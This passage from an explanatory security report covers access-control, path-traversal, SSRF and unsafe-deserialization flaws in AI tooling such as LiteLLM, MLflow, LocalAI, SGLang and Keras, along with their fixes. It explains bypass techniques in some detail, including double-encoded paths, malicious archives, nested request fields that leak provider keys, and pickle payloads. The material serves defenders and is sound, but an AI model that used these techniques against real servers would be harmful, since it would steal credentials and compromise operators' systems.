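huntr may have reasoned that an attacker without permission for a record has no relevant privileges. But CVSS asks what access the attacker must have before the attack, and an account is access. For a school that creates accounts only for its staff, the distinction separates an attack by anybody on the internet from an attack by a colleague or someone who has stolen a colleague's password.

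### Identifiers that nobody can guess

If a server numbers its records 512, 513, 514 and so on, an attacker can write a script that counts upwards and collects every record. Many developers use long random identifiers instead. A common type, the version 4 UUID, has 122 random bits, or about 5.3 × 10³⁶ possible values. On a server with a million records, an attacker making 1,000 guesses a second would need roughly 10²⁰ years to guess one.

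Random identifiers are therefore a good defence against guessing, but they do not replace a permission check, because people don't treat identifiers as secrets. Identifiers appear in web addresses, logs, exported files, screenshots and the server's responses to other requests. After an administrator removes someone's access to a project, that person may still have its identifier in their browser history.

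To exploit CVE-2024-5714, an attacker first had to obtain valid user and project identifiers, according to Protect AI's *Improper Access Control Allowing Unauthorized Project and User Manipulation* (2024). This may be why both huntr and NIST rated the flaw's attack complexity High. Their other ratings were the same as for the external-user flaw, so the higher complexity alone lowered huntr's score from 9.1 to 7.4 and NIST's from 8.1 to 6.8. That seems a sizable reduction for a requirement that delays an outsider but may not delay an insider at all.

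### LiteLLM: any account could change the settings

LiteLLM, the gateway that holds an organisation's keys to paid AI services, lacked a role check on the endpoint for changing its settings (CVE-2026-35029). The server required a valid API key but did not check whether the key's holder was an administrator, according to *Security Update* by Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM. This was broken authorization but not an IDOR, because the settings belong to the server as a whole and the attacker had no identifier to change.

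The consequences were worse than in most of Lunary's flaws because the settings control so much. NVD's *CVE-2026-35029 Detail* (2026) lists reading files on the server, taking over administrators' accounts and running the attacker's own code. GitHub scored the flaw 8.7 under version 4 of CVSS and set the required privileges to Low, so this score does reflect that the attacker needs an account.

At least two groups found the flaw. Dholakia and Jaffer credit Lakera, an AI security company. In *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM*, Müller describes finding it on 24 February 2026 and demonstrating it on version 1.81.12 as a regular user. On 1 April, LiteLLM released a patch that requires the administrator role for this endpoint. LiteLLM gives 1.83.0 as the fixed version. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* gave 1.83.9 in October 2026, but the article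 also covered a second flaw.

There is limited evidence of attackers' interest in the flaw. Zenity, a security company, ran decoy servers from February to June 2026 and recorded about 1,000 requests to the settings endpoint. The first arrived on 7 April, the day after the CVE record was published. Zenity's *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* presents this as abuse of the flaw, but almost all the traffic carried either no key or a default administrator key from the documentation, and Zenity saw no low-privilege keys in use. A default administrator key already gives its holder full control, so an attacker using one does not need to exploit the missing role check. The attackers used techniques from the CVE record, but were apparently looking for servers that required no key or still accepted the default one.

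LiteLLM's developers then had to deal with related flaws that researchers had reported in February. A user could create an API key with a list of the endpoints it might call. The developers meant this list to restrict the key, but one part of the code also treated it as permission, so an ordinary user could create a key that reached administrators' endpoints. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* found the same unchecked list in every endpoint that created or changed keys, and the full repair took three code changes. OSV's *CVE-2026-47101* (2026) lists versions before 1.83.14 as affected. In another flaw, CVE-2026-47102, the server checked that users were editing their own record but let them edit every field in it, including their role, so they could make themselves administrators.

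### Repairs that cover every endpoint

With central authorization, every request passes through one piece of code that checks identity and role before any endpoint runs. Each endpoint declares which roles may use it, and the central code refuses requests to any endpoint without a declaration. If a developer forgets the declaration, somebody notices because the feature fails for everyone. When endpoints do their own checks instead, a forgotten check lets unauthorized people use the feature, and there may be no sign of a problem.

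A mistake in the central code, however, affects everything that depends on it, as with Lunary's project check. Obsidian Security likewise traces the LiteLLM flaws to each layer relying on an earlier one to check permissions. It recommends that sensitive endpoints, such as those that change roles, check the user's permission again. This second check takes a few lines of code and would have stopped a user whose key had got past the central one.

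Central code usually can't check ownership, because the record of which project prompt 513 belongs to is in the database. An unsafe endpoint looks up `prompt where id = 513`, while a safer one looks up `prompt where id = 513 and org_id = 7`, where 7 is the logged-in user's organisation. If the prompt belongs to another organisation, the query finds nothing and the server returns "not found", which also avoids confirming that the prompt exists. The server must take the organisation number from the login session, since an attacker could change one in the request as easily as a prompt number. Protect AI's *Broken Access Control in SAML Functionality* (2024) similarly recommends that, for the login settings, the server compare the organisation in the user's token with the one in the request.

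Developers can put this condition in a shared function that all endpoints must use, and some databases, including PostgreSQL, can add it to every query automatically. Where access differs between projects, the condition must name both the organisation and the projects the user may access. Requests that create links between records need a further check. In CVE-2024-5714, the server wrote new rows to the access table, so limiting what it could read would not have helped. It should have looked up each project in the request and confirmed its owner before writing.

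Tests can catch permission checks that developers forgot to add. Ordinary tests log in as an authorized user and confirm that a feature works, so they pass whether or not the check exists. A permission test logs in as an unauthorized user, calls the same endpoint, and fails unless the server refuses the request. The program can generate the list of endpoints, so new ones are tested without anyone having to add them. Testing 100 endpoints with four kinds of unauthorized user takes 400 requests, which a computer can send in about a minute.

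| Wrong user | What the test tries | A flaw it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with no account | Every endpoint that should need a login | LocalAI's unprotected paths |
| A member with a limited role | Administrators' endpoints | CVE-2026-35029 |
| A member of the organisation without access to the project | The project's records | CVE-2024-4146 |
| A member of another organisation | The first organisation's projects, prompts and users | CVE-2024-1625 and CVE-2024-1626 |

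Tests that only change the user will miss some flaws. A request may contain several identifiers, as in CVE-2024-5714, and the test should replace them one at a time, because a server may check the user's organisation but not the project's. All four tests in the table would miss the self-promotion flaw in LiteLLM, since the user was editing their own record. To catch it, a test has to try changing each protected field and then read the record back to see whether the field changed.

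Operators can do a small version of this without reading code. After the October 2026 findings, the security company Check Point advised them to confirm that limited roles actually restrict what users can do, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A school, for example, could create a read-only account on a test copy of the gateway and, after every upgrade, try to change a setting with it.

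## File paths, archives and outbound requests

AI application frameworks often work with files and addresses that users supply. LocalAI downloads models from addresses in a configuration file. MLflow saves the files from each training run, called artifacts, in a location that a user can set. ChuanhuChatGPT loads prompt templates by name and accepts uploaded documents. LiteLLM forwards requests to whatever model provider someone has configured. Escape, which sells automated security tests, looked for places in LiteLLM where a user can give the server an address to fetch. Its candidates included health checks, connection tests, document imports and callbacks to other services.

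A permission check alone does not make these features safe. A user who is allowed to load a prompt template should not be able to load the server's password file in its place. Developers therefore also have to restrict which files and servers each name or address can reach.

### A name that leads out of its folder

Suppose a server keeps its prompt templates in `/srv/app/templates`. When a user asks for `maths.txt`, the program adds the name to the folder's path and opens `/srv/app/templates/maths.txt`. In a path, two dots mean "go up one folder". If the user asks for `../../secrets.txt`, the operating system goes up two folders and opens `/srv/secrets.txt`. Security researchers call this path traversal.

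Sometimes an attacker can do without `../` by giving an absolute path such as `/srv/secrets.txt`, which starts from the top of the file system. Python's usual function for joining paths drops the base folder if the second part is absolute, so the program opens the file the user named.

The harm depends on what the program does with the file. Protect AI's October 2024 list includes several examples from ChuanhuChatGPT. Its prompt-template loader let attackers read files (scored 7.5), its handling of JSON files let them delete files (8.2), and another flaw let them create folders anywhere on the server (7.5). Version 20240918 fixed all of these. In vulnerability records, "arbitrary" file read, write or deletion in practice means any file that the server program's account has permission to access.

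### Archives that decide where their files go

An archive, such as a tar or zip file, packs many files into one and stores a name for each. The program that extracts the archive joins each name to a destination folder. Whoever made the archive chose those names, so if the program does not check them, it can write a file outside that folder, just as it can with an unchecked name typed by a user.

LocalAI's version of this flaw is CVE-2024-6868. A model's configuration can list extra files for the server to download, and LocalAI automatically extracted any archives among them. It had checks to keep downloaded files inside its models folder, but extraction bypassed them in version 2.17.1, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-6868* (2024).

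INCIBE's entry classes the error as "link following", which is harder to spot than a name full of dots. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another location. An archive can contain a link that points outside the models folder, followed by an ordinary file whose path goes through the link. That file is then written outside the folder, even though neither file's path contains dots or starts from the top of the file system. Protect AI's *Arbitrary File Write via Automatic Archive Extraction* (2024) recommends rejecting archives that contain symbolic links and restricting extraction to the intended folder. LocalAI fixed the flaw in version 2.18.1.

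Protect AI scored this LocalAI flaw 8.1, while INCIBE shows 9.8, the score for an attacker who needs no account and no help from another user. The 9.8 is reasonable for a server with the quickstart settings, where anyone who can reach LocalAI can ask it to install a model. If the operator has set an API key, the attacker would need the key or have to persuade an administrator to install a model from a malicious configuration.

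The Deep Java Library (DJL), which Java programs use to run deep-learning models, needed several attempts to fix its extraction code. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-2914* (2024) reports that version 0.26.0 let tar entries overwrite files elsewhere on the system and that version 0.27.0 fixed this. But DJL's function for unpacking tar files checked only for relative paths that led outside the target folder, not for absolute paths, as Tenable's *CVE-2024-8396* (2024) explains. Version 0.28.0 added that check. In January 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-0851* (2025) reported that DJL's tar and zip functions could still write files to arbitrary locations.

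CVE-2024-8396, the DJL entry on the October 2024 list, is probably the same flaw as one already on record. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-37902* (2024), published four months earlier, describes the same missing check for absolute paths and gives the same fixed version. INCIBE lists a score of 10.0 for the earlier record, while Protect AI gave the later one 7.8.

Developers have continued to make this mistake in newer features. LiteLLM lets users upload "skills", packages of instructions and files for a model, as zip archives. Before version 1.83.7, extracting a crafted archive could write files outside the intended folder, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3477* (2026). Until version 3.7.0, an MLflow function extracted tar files without checking their entries' paths, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package*. Some AI model file formats are archives too, so opening a model can carry the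 same risk.

### From writing a file to running code

A file that an attacker places on a server has no effect until a program runs it or follows instructions in it, but servers have many files that programs use this way. LocalAI's inference engines, or backends, have their files on the same disk as the models. If an attacker overwrites a backend's program file, LocalAI will run the attacker's program the next time it starts that backend. The record for CVE-2024-6868 describes this route to remote code execution.

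Tenable's entry for the DJL flaw mentions unauthorized SSH access. SSH is the usual way to log in to a remote server, and the server keeps a file listing the keys it accepts. An attacker who can write to that file can add their own key and log in normally. Protect AI's *TarSlip Vulnerability* describes more general targets, such as a folder of executable programs or a system configuration file.

These attacks work only if the server's account can write to the target file. An operator who runs the server under a restricted account with read-only program files blocks the backend route, even if the extraction code is faulty. According to OSV's entry on LiteLLM's skills, whether that flaw leads to code execution also depends on the deployment and on which paths are writable. Many people run AI tools in containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the machine, so an attacker may gain control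 of only the container. For a gateway, that would still include the keys to paid AI services.

A flaw that lets attackers read files can be nearly as damaging as one that lets them write files. GitLab's *CVE-2024-3848* (2024), on a flaw in MLflow, warns that attackers could read SSH and cloud keys, which would let them log in to other systems without exploiting another flaw.

### MLflow: checking one path and using another

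MLflow's developers wrote checks against path traversal, but researchers repeatedly found ways around them. The first flaw in the series, CVE-2023-1177, affected versions before 2.2.1, according to Meterian. Version 2.3.0 then closed a bypass of the 2.2.1 fix, as GitLab's *CVE-2023-2780* (2023) records. Several later flaws arose because MLflow checked a path in one form and used it in another.

| CVE record | What MLflow checked | What MLflow used | Fixed in |
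|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-6831 | The path before decoding | The decoded path | 2.9.2 |
| CVE-2023-6976 | A cleaned copy of the path | The user's original text | 2.9.2 |
| CVE-2024-1560 | The path decoded once | The path decoded twice | After 2.9.2 |
| CVE-2024-1594 | The address without its fragment | The fragment as well | 2.11.3 |
| CVE-2024-3848 | The address without its fragment | The fragment as well | 2.12.1 |

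The decoding flaws arise because web addresses can represent a character as a percent sign and a code, so that a slash becomes `%2F`. According to Miggo's *CVE-2023-6831*, MLflow's checking function looked for dangerous patterns before decoding the path, so it missed encoded ones. The fix was to decode the path before checking it.

That fix failed where another part of the program decoded the path again. The percent sign has its own code, `%25`, so a slash encoded twice is `%252F`. Decoding it once gives `%2F`, which contains no slash and passes the check, and decoding it again gives the slash. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-1560* (2024), an extra decoding step in MLflow's code for deleting artifacts let attackers delete arbitrary folders on the server.

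CVE-2023-6976 was a simpler mistake. The checking function returned a safe version of the path, but the calling code ignored it and used the user's text instead, as Miggo's *CVE-2023-6976* explains. The developers fixed this by assigning the function's result to the variable that the rest of the code used. A related flaw was in the code that registers a new version of a model. MLflow checked one form of the address where the model's files were supposed to be, then stored the original, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1653*. The danger came later, when a different endpoint fetched a file from the stored address.

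The last two rows of the table involve the fragment, the part of a web address after a `#`, which browsers use to jump to a heading on a page. MLflow's check ignored the fragment, but the code that opened the file used it, as Protect AI's *Path Traversal Bypass in Artifact Retrieval* (2024) describes. MLflow had fixed a related flaw in version 2.9.2 in December 2023 (GitLab's *CVE-2023-6909* (2023)). By April 2024, researchers had reported that a `#` in place of a `?` got past the checks in that version, according to GitLab's *CVE-2024-1483* (2024). INCIBE's *CVE-2024-1594* (2024) describes its flaw as similar to the December one but in a different part of the address. The developers seem to have blocked only the particular form of attack in each report, and the next researcher tried another.

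Seven MLflow endpoints, including those for listing and downloading files, relied on the same faulty path-checking function, according to a huntr report reproduced by Vulners. Correcting that function could fix all seven, provided that each endpoint uses the path the function returns.

### Resolving the path before checking it

A filter that searches for forbidden text has to anticipate every way of writing it. A more reliable method works out which file the path really leads to and checks that:

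1. Decode the name exactly once.
2. Join it to the base folder.
3. Resolve the result, which removes the double dots and follows any symbolic links.
4. Refuse the request unless the resolved path is inside the base folder.
5. Open the resolved path, and discard the user's text.

In the example above, `../../secrets.txt` resolves to `/srv/secrets.txt`, which is outside `/srv/app/templates`, so the server refuses it however the user encoded the dots. The fourth step should compare whole folder names, because a program that only tests whether the resolved path begins with the text `/srv/app/templates` would also accept `/srv/app/templates-old/keys.txt`.

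Where possible, developers can avoid the problem by having the server store each upload under a random name that it generates. The server keeps the user's original file name in a database to show on screen.

The program has to apply these steps to each archive entry before writing it, and reject links unless it needs them. Since version 3.14, Python's standard tar library has by default refused entries that lead outside the destination folder. Extracting into an empty temporary folder, under an account that can write nowhere else, limits the damage if the check is flawed.

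### Making the gateway send its key to a stranger

An address supplied by a user can be as dangerous as a file name supplied by one. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. The server may be able to reach machines that the attacker can't, and it may attach credentials the attacker doesn't have.

CVE-2026-59823, a flaw in LiteLLM, exposed credentials. According to ITPro, any user of the gateway could make it send a model request to a server they controlled. In the school example, a teacher's account would have been enough. LiteLLM would have prepared the request as if for OpenAI, attached the school's OpenAI key, and sent both to the teacher's server, which could record the key. The teacher could then have called OpenAI directly at the school's expense, bypassing the gateway's budgets and logs.

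Check Point published the flaw on 13 October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and gave 1.83.9 as the fixed version. ITPro called it critical, but TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives its score as 5.3 (Medium), which is low for a flaw that exposes a key anyone can use to spend money.

LiteLLM's developers first dealt with this kind of theft two years earlier. In version 1.38.10, users could set `api_base`, the address of the model provider, in an ordinary chat request, and LiteLLM would send the OpenAI key to that address (CVE-2024-6587), according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1547* (2026). Version 1.44.8 added a guard that rejected requests containing `api_base`.

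The guard checked only the top-level fields of a request, but a field can contain other fields. The endpoint for testing a connection to a provider expected `api_base` inside another field, so the guard missed it. In April 2026 Escape confirmed three endpoints that would contact an address of the user's choosing. Two required an administrator's key, but the third, for importing documents, was open to any user. It called its address field `file_url`, a name the guard did not check for. As with MLflow, the developers had blocked the form of attack described in the original report. That report concerned chat requests, where `api_base` is at the top level and the guard did work, although Escape writes that it failed even on the endpoint it was built for.

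A similar flaw remained after the fix that Check Point described. OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026), published six weeks before Check Point's announcement, reports that any logged-in user could still redirect requests and collect the provider's key in versions before 1.88.6, and in the newer line from 1.89.0 until 1.96.2. The checks missed some fields completely and missed others when a user nested them or wrote them in a different format. An organisation that followed the October advice and stopped at 1.83.9 would have remained vulnerable to nearly the same theft.

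### Internal addresses and the attacks on decoy servers

The October 2024 list includes an SSRF flaw in ChuanhuChatGPT's code for processing uploads. The flaw scored 7.3, and Protect AI told users to upgrade to version 20240410. An upload handler has no obvious reason to attach a provider's key to its requests, so the main danger of such a flaw is the server's access to the internal network. For example, a firewall may block outsiders from a school's internal database but allow requests from the school's chat server. MLflow also had an SSRF flaw, which it fixed in version 2.9.2, according to OODA Loop, a news and analysis site.

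On a cloud machine, the internal address most valuable to an attacker is usually that of the metadata service, from which programs on the machine can request temporary credentials to the owner's cloud account. Escape found that LiteLLM's document import would try to contact this address, but Escape obtained no credentials because its test server was not on Amazon's cloud. Some metadata services also require a special header or token, which a simple redirected request would lack.

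Attackers have tried these methods on LiteLLM. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports 2,721 requests to its decoy servers from 21 addresses between 7 April and 1 June 2026. All but 17 went to the connection-test endpoint, where the guard did not work, and most of those 17 targeted the metadata service. The attackers were trying to make LiteLLM look up its administrator key, the "master key", and send it to their server. When Zenity Labs replayed one of the requests against a real copy of LiteLLM, it received the key.

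Like the requests to the settings endpoint, these worked only on servers that had no key or still had the documentation's example key, so the attackers could not have gained a new master key. But a successful reply would have identified a vulnerable server, and the same method could fetch the provider keys stored beside the master key. Zenity Labs found that version 1.83.14 does not let requests look up stored secrets this way.

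### Controlling where requests go

The most direct fix is a list of permitted destinations. A school that uses only OpenAI and Anthropic can let its gateway contact those two services and block all other outbound requests. A list of forbidden addresses is weaker, because an attacker needs only one address that the developers forgot.

The program has to apply the list to the address it actually contacts. The owner of a domain name controls where it points, and can switch it from a harmless machine to an internal one just after the program checks it. A permitted site can also redirect the request elsewhere. The program should look up the name once, check the resulting IP address, connect to that same address, and repeat these steps for every redirect.

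Operators can add a second barrier outside the program. Zenity Labs recommends a network filter that stops the gateway from contacting the metadata service, internal machines and any host the operator has not approved. The filter works regardless of which field contains the address, so it would have covered the nested requests that LiteLLM's guard missed. It must still allow any internal model server the gateway uses.

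For a gateway, developers should also tie each stored key to its provider's address. If a user supplies a different address, the gateway should remove the stored key and require the user to supply their own. In CVE-2026-84377, according to OSV's record, LiteLLM applied the user's address without clearing the operator's key. With the key removed, an attacker's server would receive only the attacker's own prompt. Operators who find signs that someone exploited one of these flaws should replace their provider keys as well as upgrade, because upgrading LiteLLM does not invalidate a stolen key.

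## Code hidden in serialized data and model files

Some file formats can run code when a program opens them, so an attacker may be able to take over a server even if it saves every downloaded model in the right folder. Inference servers also use these formats for messages between their own processes. If one of those processes accepts messages from the network, an attacker can send the code directly, without a model file.

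### How loading data can run code

A running program holds its data as objects, such as a set of options or a table of model weights. Serialization converts objects into bytes that the program can save or send, and deserialization rebuilds the objects from those bytes. AI software does both constantly. For example, a training program saves a finished model to disk, and a model too large for one graphics processor runs as several processes that keep sending each other objects.

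JSON, a common format on the web, can describe only simple data: text, numbers, true or false, lists and named fields. Python programs use many other kinds of object, so the language has its own format, pickle, which can store nearly all of them. A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding an object. For the fraction 3/4, they amount to this:

1. Find `Fraction` in Python's standard library.
2. Take the numbers 3 and 4.
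3. Call `Fraction` with those numbers and keep the result.

The loader will do the same with any function the pickle names, including one that runs operating-system commands, and it will pass that function whatever command the pickle's author wrote. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, this is why unpickling a stranger's data can run a stranger's code. The code runs before the program receives the finished object, so checking the object afterwards is too late. Python's documentation warns developers to unpickle only data they trust.

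### ShadowMQ: pickles from the network

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, describes how several inference servers unpickled data from anyone who could connect to them. Oligo, which sells software that monitors running programs, first noticed the problem in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack passed data between processes with a messaging library called ZeroMQ, whose Python version has a function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. The network connection required no password or key.

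Oligo Security told Meta about the flaw, CVE-2024-50050, on 24 September 2024. Meta fixed it on 10 October by sending JSON instead of pickles, according to The Hacker News' *Meta's Llama Framework Flaw Exposes AI Systems to Remote Code Execution Risks* (2025). The article also reports a fix in the Python version of ZeroMQ. But a year later Oligo was still telling developers not to use `recv_pyobj` on untrusted data, so the fix evidently did not make the function safe.

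Oligo Security then found nearly the same code in five other projects. Some of it was copied. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a server for language models, begins with a comment that its developers adapted it from vLLM, and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both. Oligo Security found Meta's flaw first, but the copying it traced starts with vLLM, so its evidence does not support The Hacker News's description of Meta's flaw as the root cause of the others. NVIDIA's developers, for example, may have made the same mistake independently, since `recv_pyobj` is convenient and, as Oligo Security points out, documentation rarely warns about it.

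Copied code makes fixes harder to track. Vulnerability scanners usually match the names and versions of installed packages against CVE records, so a record for vLLM produces no warning for someone running SGLang, even if both contain the same faulty file.

| Project | CVE record | What the developers did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON | Repaired in 0.0.41 |
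| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Kept pickle, but required proof that the sender holds a secret key | Repaired in 0.18.2 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format | Repaired |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine the default | Worked around, then removed with the old engine |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None in Oligo Security's report | Nothing | Unrepaired in November 2025 |
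| SGLang | None in Oligo Security's report, several in 2026 | Repaired some sockets | Partly repaired; unpatched flaws in July 2026 |

Oligo Security counts vLLM as fixed, but The Hacker News reports that the developers left the flaw in place and changed the default engine. The Hacker News is more accurate, because anyone who selected the old engine still ran the unsafe code. The developers deleted that engine in version 0.11.0, in October 2025, so upgrading removes the unsafe code. Fewer organisations probably depend on Sarathi-Serve, because it is a research project, but a scanner that relies on CVE records would not warn those that do.

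The published scores for these flaws vary widely. Meta's flaw has an official score of 6.3, but Snyk gave it 9.3. vLLM's has a score of 8.0, and TensorRT-LLM's has 8.8 in one account and 9.3 in the other. Some of the variation may come from different CVSS versions and from how each project used its sockets.

Nobody has published a good count of vulnerable servers. Oligo Security searched the internet for the bytes that ZeroMQ sends when a connection opens and found thousands of exposed sockets, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. But many other kinds of program use ZeroMQ, and the opening bytes don't show whether a program uses pickle.

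### SGLang's repeated repairs

In 2025, SGLang's developers acknowledged the flaws Oligo Security had found but only partly fixed them. In March 2026, CERT/CC published two more flaws of the same kind, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060. One was in the part of SGLang that generates images and other media, and the other was in a feature that spreads work across machines. Igor Stepansky of Orca Security, a cloud security company, found both while auditing software that serves language models. Each let an attacker without an account run code, but only if the operator had turned on the affected feature and left its socket reachable. SGLang 0.5.10 fixed both.

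In May, the GitHub Advisory Database (2026) listed CVE-2026-7301, a flaw in the scheduler for media generation. By default, the scheduler's socket accepted connections on all the machine's network interfaces and unpickled any data it received. The severity vector in that entry gives a score of 9.8. CVE-2026-14890 followed in July, affecting a backup feature for models divided into specialised parts called experts. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reports that no patch was available and that the maintainers had not replied.

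Two weeks later, CERT/CC announced six more unpatched SGLang flaws, two of which involved pickle. By the end of July, CVE records covered at least six places where SGLang unpickled data that someone could send over a network. The developers had evidently been fixing sockets one at a time as they were reported, much as Lunary's developers added ownership checks one endpoint at a time.

They had also begun a more thorough repair, moving SGLang's internal messages from pickle to msgpack. The `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` setting controls whether SGLang still uses pickle, and it was on by default in July. CERT/CC advised operators to turn it off and keep the sockets away from untrusted networks. In early December 2026, SGLang's package page listed 1.0.0 as the current release, well after the versions CERT/CC described. The page does not mention these flaws, so operators who upgrade should check the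 setting themselves.

### The same problem without pickle: Keras and Feast

Replacing pickle with JSON helps only if the program treats the JSON as plain data. Keras, a library for building neural networks, saves a model as a `.keras` file, which is a zip archive containing the weights and a JSON description of the layers. For each layer, the description lists a Python module, an item in that module, and the settings for rebuilding the layer.

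In CVE-2025-1550, the Keras loader accepted any module and function named in the model file's JSON description, including ones unrelated to neural networks, and called the function with arguments from the file. Someone who edited the JSON could therefore run code on the computer of anyone who loaded the model. Keras's `safe_mode` option, already on by default, was supposed to make loading safe. It blocked code stored inside the model file, but this attack needed only the names of functions already installed on the victim's computer.

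Version 3.9 restricted the loader to Keras's own packages. But those packages include a function that downloads a file from any address and saves it where the caller chooses, so an attacker could still use a model file to place files on the victim's computer. Version 3.11 closed this bypass, CVE-2025-8747, with a narrower rule. In another flaw, CVE-2025-9905, Keras silently ignored `safe_mode` when it loaded models in an older file format. The Hacker News also mentions an earlier bypass that used marshal, an unsafe Python module. Oligo Security described that bypass in August 2024.

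Feast, which supplies predictive models with input data such as a customer's recent purchases, had a similar flaw in how it read its configuration. Software of this kind is called a feature store. Feast's configuration files are in YAML, a text format for settings. YAML files can include tags that describe special kinds of object, and the usual Python library for YAML has several loaders that handle these tags differently. The safe loader accepts only ordinary data such as text, numbers and lists, while the unrestricted loader also creates Python objects and calls functions named in the tags.

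In Feast 0.53.0, a job that copies data into the store used the unrestricted loader to read two configuration files (CVE-2025-11157). The job runs on Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers across many machines. An attacker who could change either file could run commands in the job's container. Feast's validation of the settings did not prevent this because it ran after the files were loaded. Switching to the safe loader fixes the flaw and requires changing only a few characters.

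The Feast flaw is harder to exploit than the ShadowMQ flaws because the attacker must already be able to edit the configuration. Someone with that access can usually do a lot of damage without the flaw, so it matters most where an organisation lets more people edit settings than run code. A data analyst, for example, might have permission to change which tables Feast reads but not to use the database passwords available to the job.

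### Whose fault is a dangerous model file?

Some maintainers reject reports about pickle files because they consider loading an untrusted model to be the user's own risk. They have a reasonable case, since Python's documentation warns about pickle prominently and a library on someone's laptop can't determine whether a file came from a trustworthy source. They argue that opening a pickle is like running a downloaded program, which isn't treated as a vulnerability in the operating system when the user chose to run it.

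huntr mostly took this side. huntr's *Participation Guidelines* told researchers that it would probably mark a report as informational, meaning no bounty, if it concerned a local library that loads pickle files. The guidelines made an exception for libraries with a built-in network server that let remote users upload pickles and so run code. (huntr also ran a separate bounty programme for model files.)

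The exception makes sense. A data scientist who loads a file on their own computer chooses the file and takes the risk. When a server unpickles network messages, anyone who can reach the socket chooses the data, and the operator may not know that the socket exists. One of SGLang's July flaws, CVE-2026-15976, combined the two situations. A request could make the server load new weights from any public Hugging Face repository the sender chose, and the server used pickle for some files.

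The maintainers' argument is weaker for Keras. Its developers offered a mode they called safe, so users had good reason to think they could open a stranger's model with it. A failure of that mode is a flaw in Keras, even if every attack begins with a user loading a malicious file. AI frameworks also encourage people to load strangers' files, and few people who install a model from LocalAI's gallery would think they were running a program.

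In March, CERT/CC also assigned a CVE number, CVE-2026-3989, to a flaw that huntr might well have classed as informational under its guidelines. The flaw is in a small SGLang script that replays saved crash reports. To exploit it, an attacker would have to give the victim a malicious report or get write access to the folder where SGLang saves the reports. CERT/CC described the flaw as having low applicability but high impact.

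The advice to load only trusted files also works only if those files stay unchanged. SC Media's *Google Cloud Vertex AI SDK flaw allowed model hijacking and code execution* describes an attack on developers who uploaded their own models to Vertex AI, Google's cloud machine learning service. If a developer did not choose a storage location, Google's Python library picked one with a predictable name. An attacker could create that location first, in their own account, and receive the developer's upload. The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to replace the model with a malicious one before Google's servers loaded it. Google has since added random characters to the names and a check on who owns the location. The developers had trusted only their own files, so the responsibility was Google's.

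### Safetensors and other formats that contain only data

Safetensors is a file format that stores model weights without any instructions for the loader to follow. The file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which is JSON and lists each table of weights with its name, dimensions, number type and start and end positions. The rest of the file is the weights. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights at 4 bytes each takes up 4,000,000 bytes, and the loader can check that the start and end positions are exactly that far apart. A safetensors file has no way to name a function, so the attack on pickle doesn't work.

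The program that reads such a file can still have errors. Ollama, which like LocalAI runs models on a user's own hardware, recently had a flaw in how it handled GGUF, another common format for storing language models without pickle. Before version 0.17.1, Ollama did not properly check the sizes that a GGUF file declared, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026). If a file declared 4,000,000 bytes of weights but contained only 1,000, Ollama would read the missing 3,999,000 bytes from whatever came next in its memory while converting the model, and save them as weights.

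That memory could include API keys and other users' conversations. An attacker could then tell the server to upload the new model to a registry the attacker controlled, and read the contents there. Ollama has no login by default, and Cyera, which named the flaw, estimated that it affected over 300,000 servers. The flaw, CVE-2026-7482, has a severity score of 9.1. It let attackers read data but not run code, so GGUF did prevent the code execution that a malicious pickle can cause.

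Many model files also include a chat template, a short text that sets how the server arranges a conversation before giving it to the model. Templates are often written in Jinja2, a language with loops and conditions that can reach Python's own functions unless the developer runs it in a restricted mode. Snyk reports that SGLang ran templates without that restriction, so a crafted model file could execute code through its template. Snyk lists no fixed version. Banning pickle would not stop this attack if an organisation still accepted any chat template.

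### Restricted loaders

Developers who can't give up pickle can limit the functions that it may call. OpenSSF's *pyscg-0023*, a secure-coding guide from an industry foundation for open-source security, recommends this along with a preference for text formats such as JSON and YAML. (Feast's flaw shows that YAML needs the safe loader as well.)

A restricted loader can use a list of forbidden functions or a list of permitted ones. SGLang's restricted loader, SafeUnpickler, used a forbidden list. Python's standard library alone has thousands of functions, and many can start a program or load code indirectly. The list was incomplete, and according to CVE-2026-15969, an attacker could get past it and run commands without logging in.

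PyTorch, the library that most AI researchers use to build models, takes the safer approach. Its loading function has a `weights_only` option, on by default since version 2.6, that permits only the few functions needed to rebuild weights. Before version 2.6, however, a crafted file could run code even with the option on (CVE-2025-32434). A later flaw, CVE-2026-15976, was in SGLang, which could fall back to loading a file with the option off. Such a fallback is tempting because some older models fail to load under the restriction, but a malicious file may fail for the same reason, and the fallback then runs its code.

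### Authenticated channels

NVIDIA's fix for TensorRT-LLM keeps pickle but checks who sent each message. The sender and receiver share a secret key, which the sender uses to calculate a short code, called an HMAC, from the message and attach it. The receiver repeats the calculation and unpickles the message only if the codes match. Someone without the key can't produce a valid code for a new or altered message. The receiver should compare the codes in constant time, for the same reason as with LocalAI's API keys.

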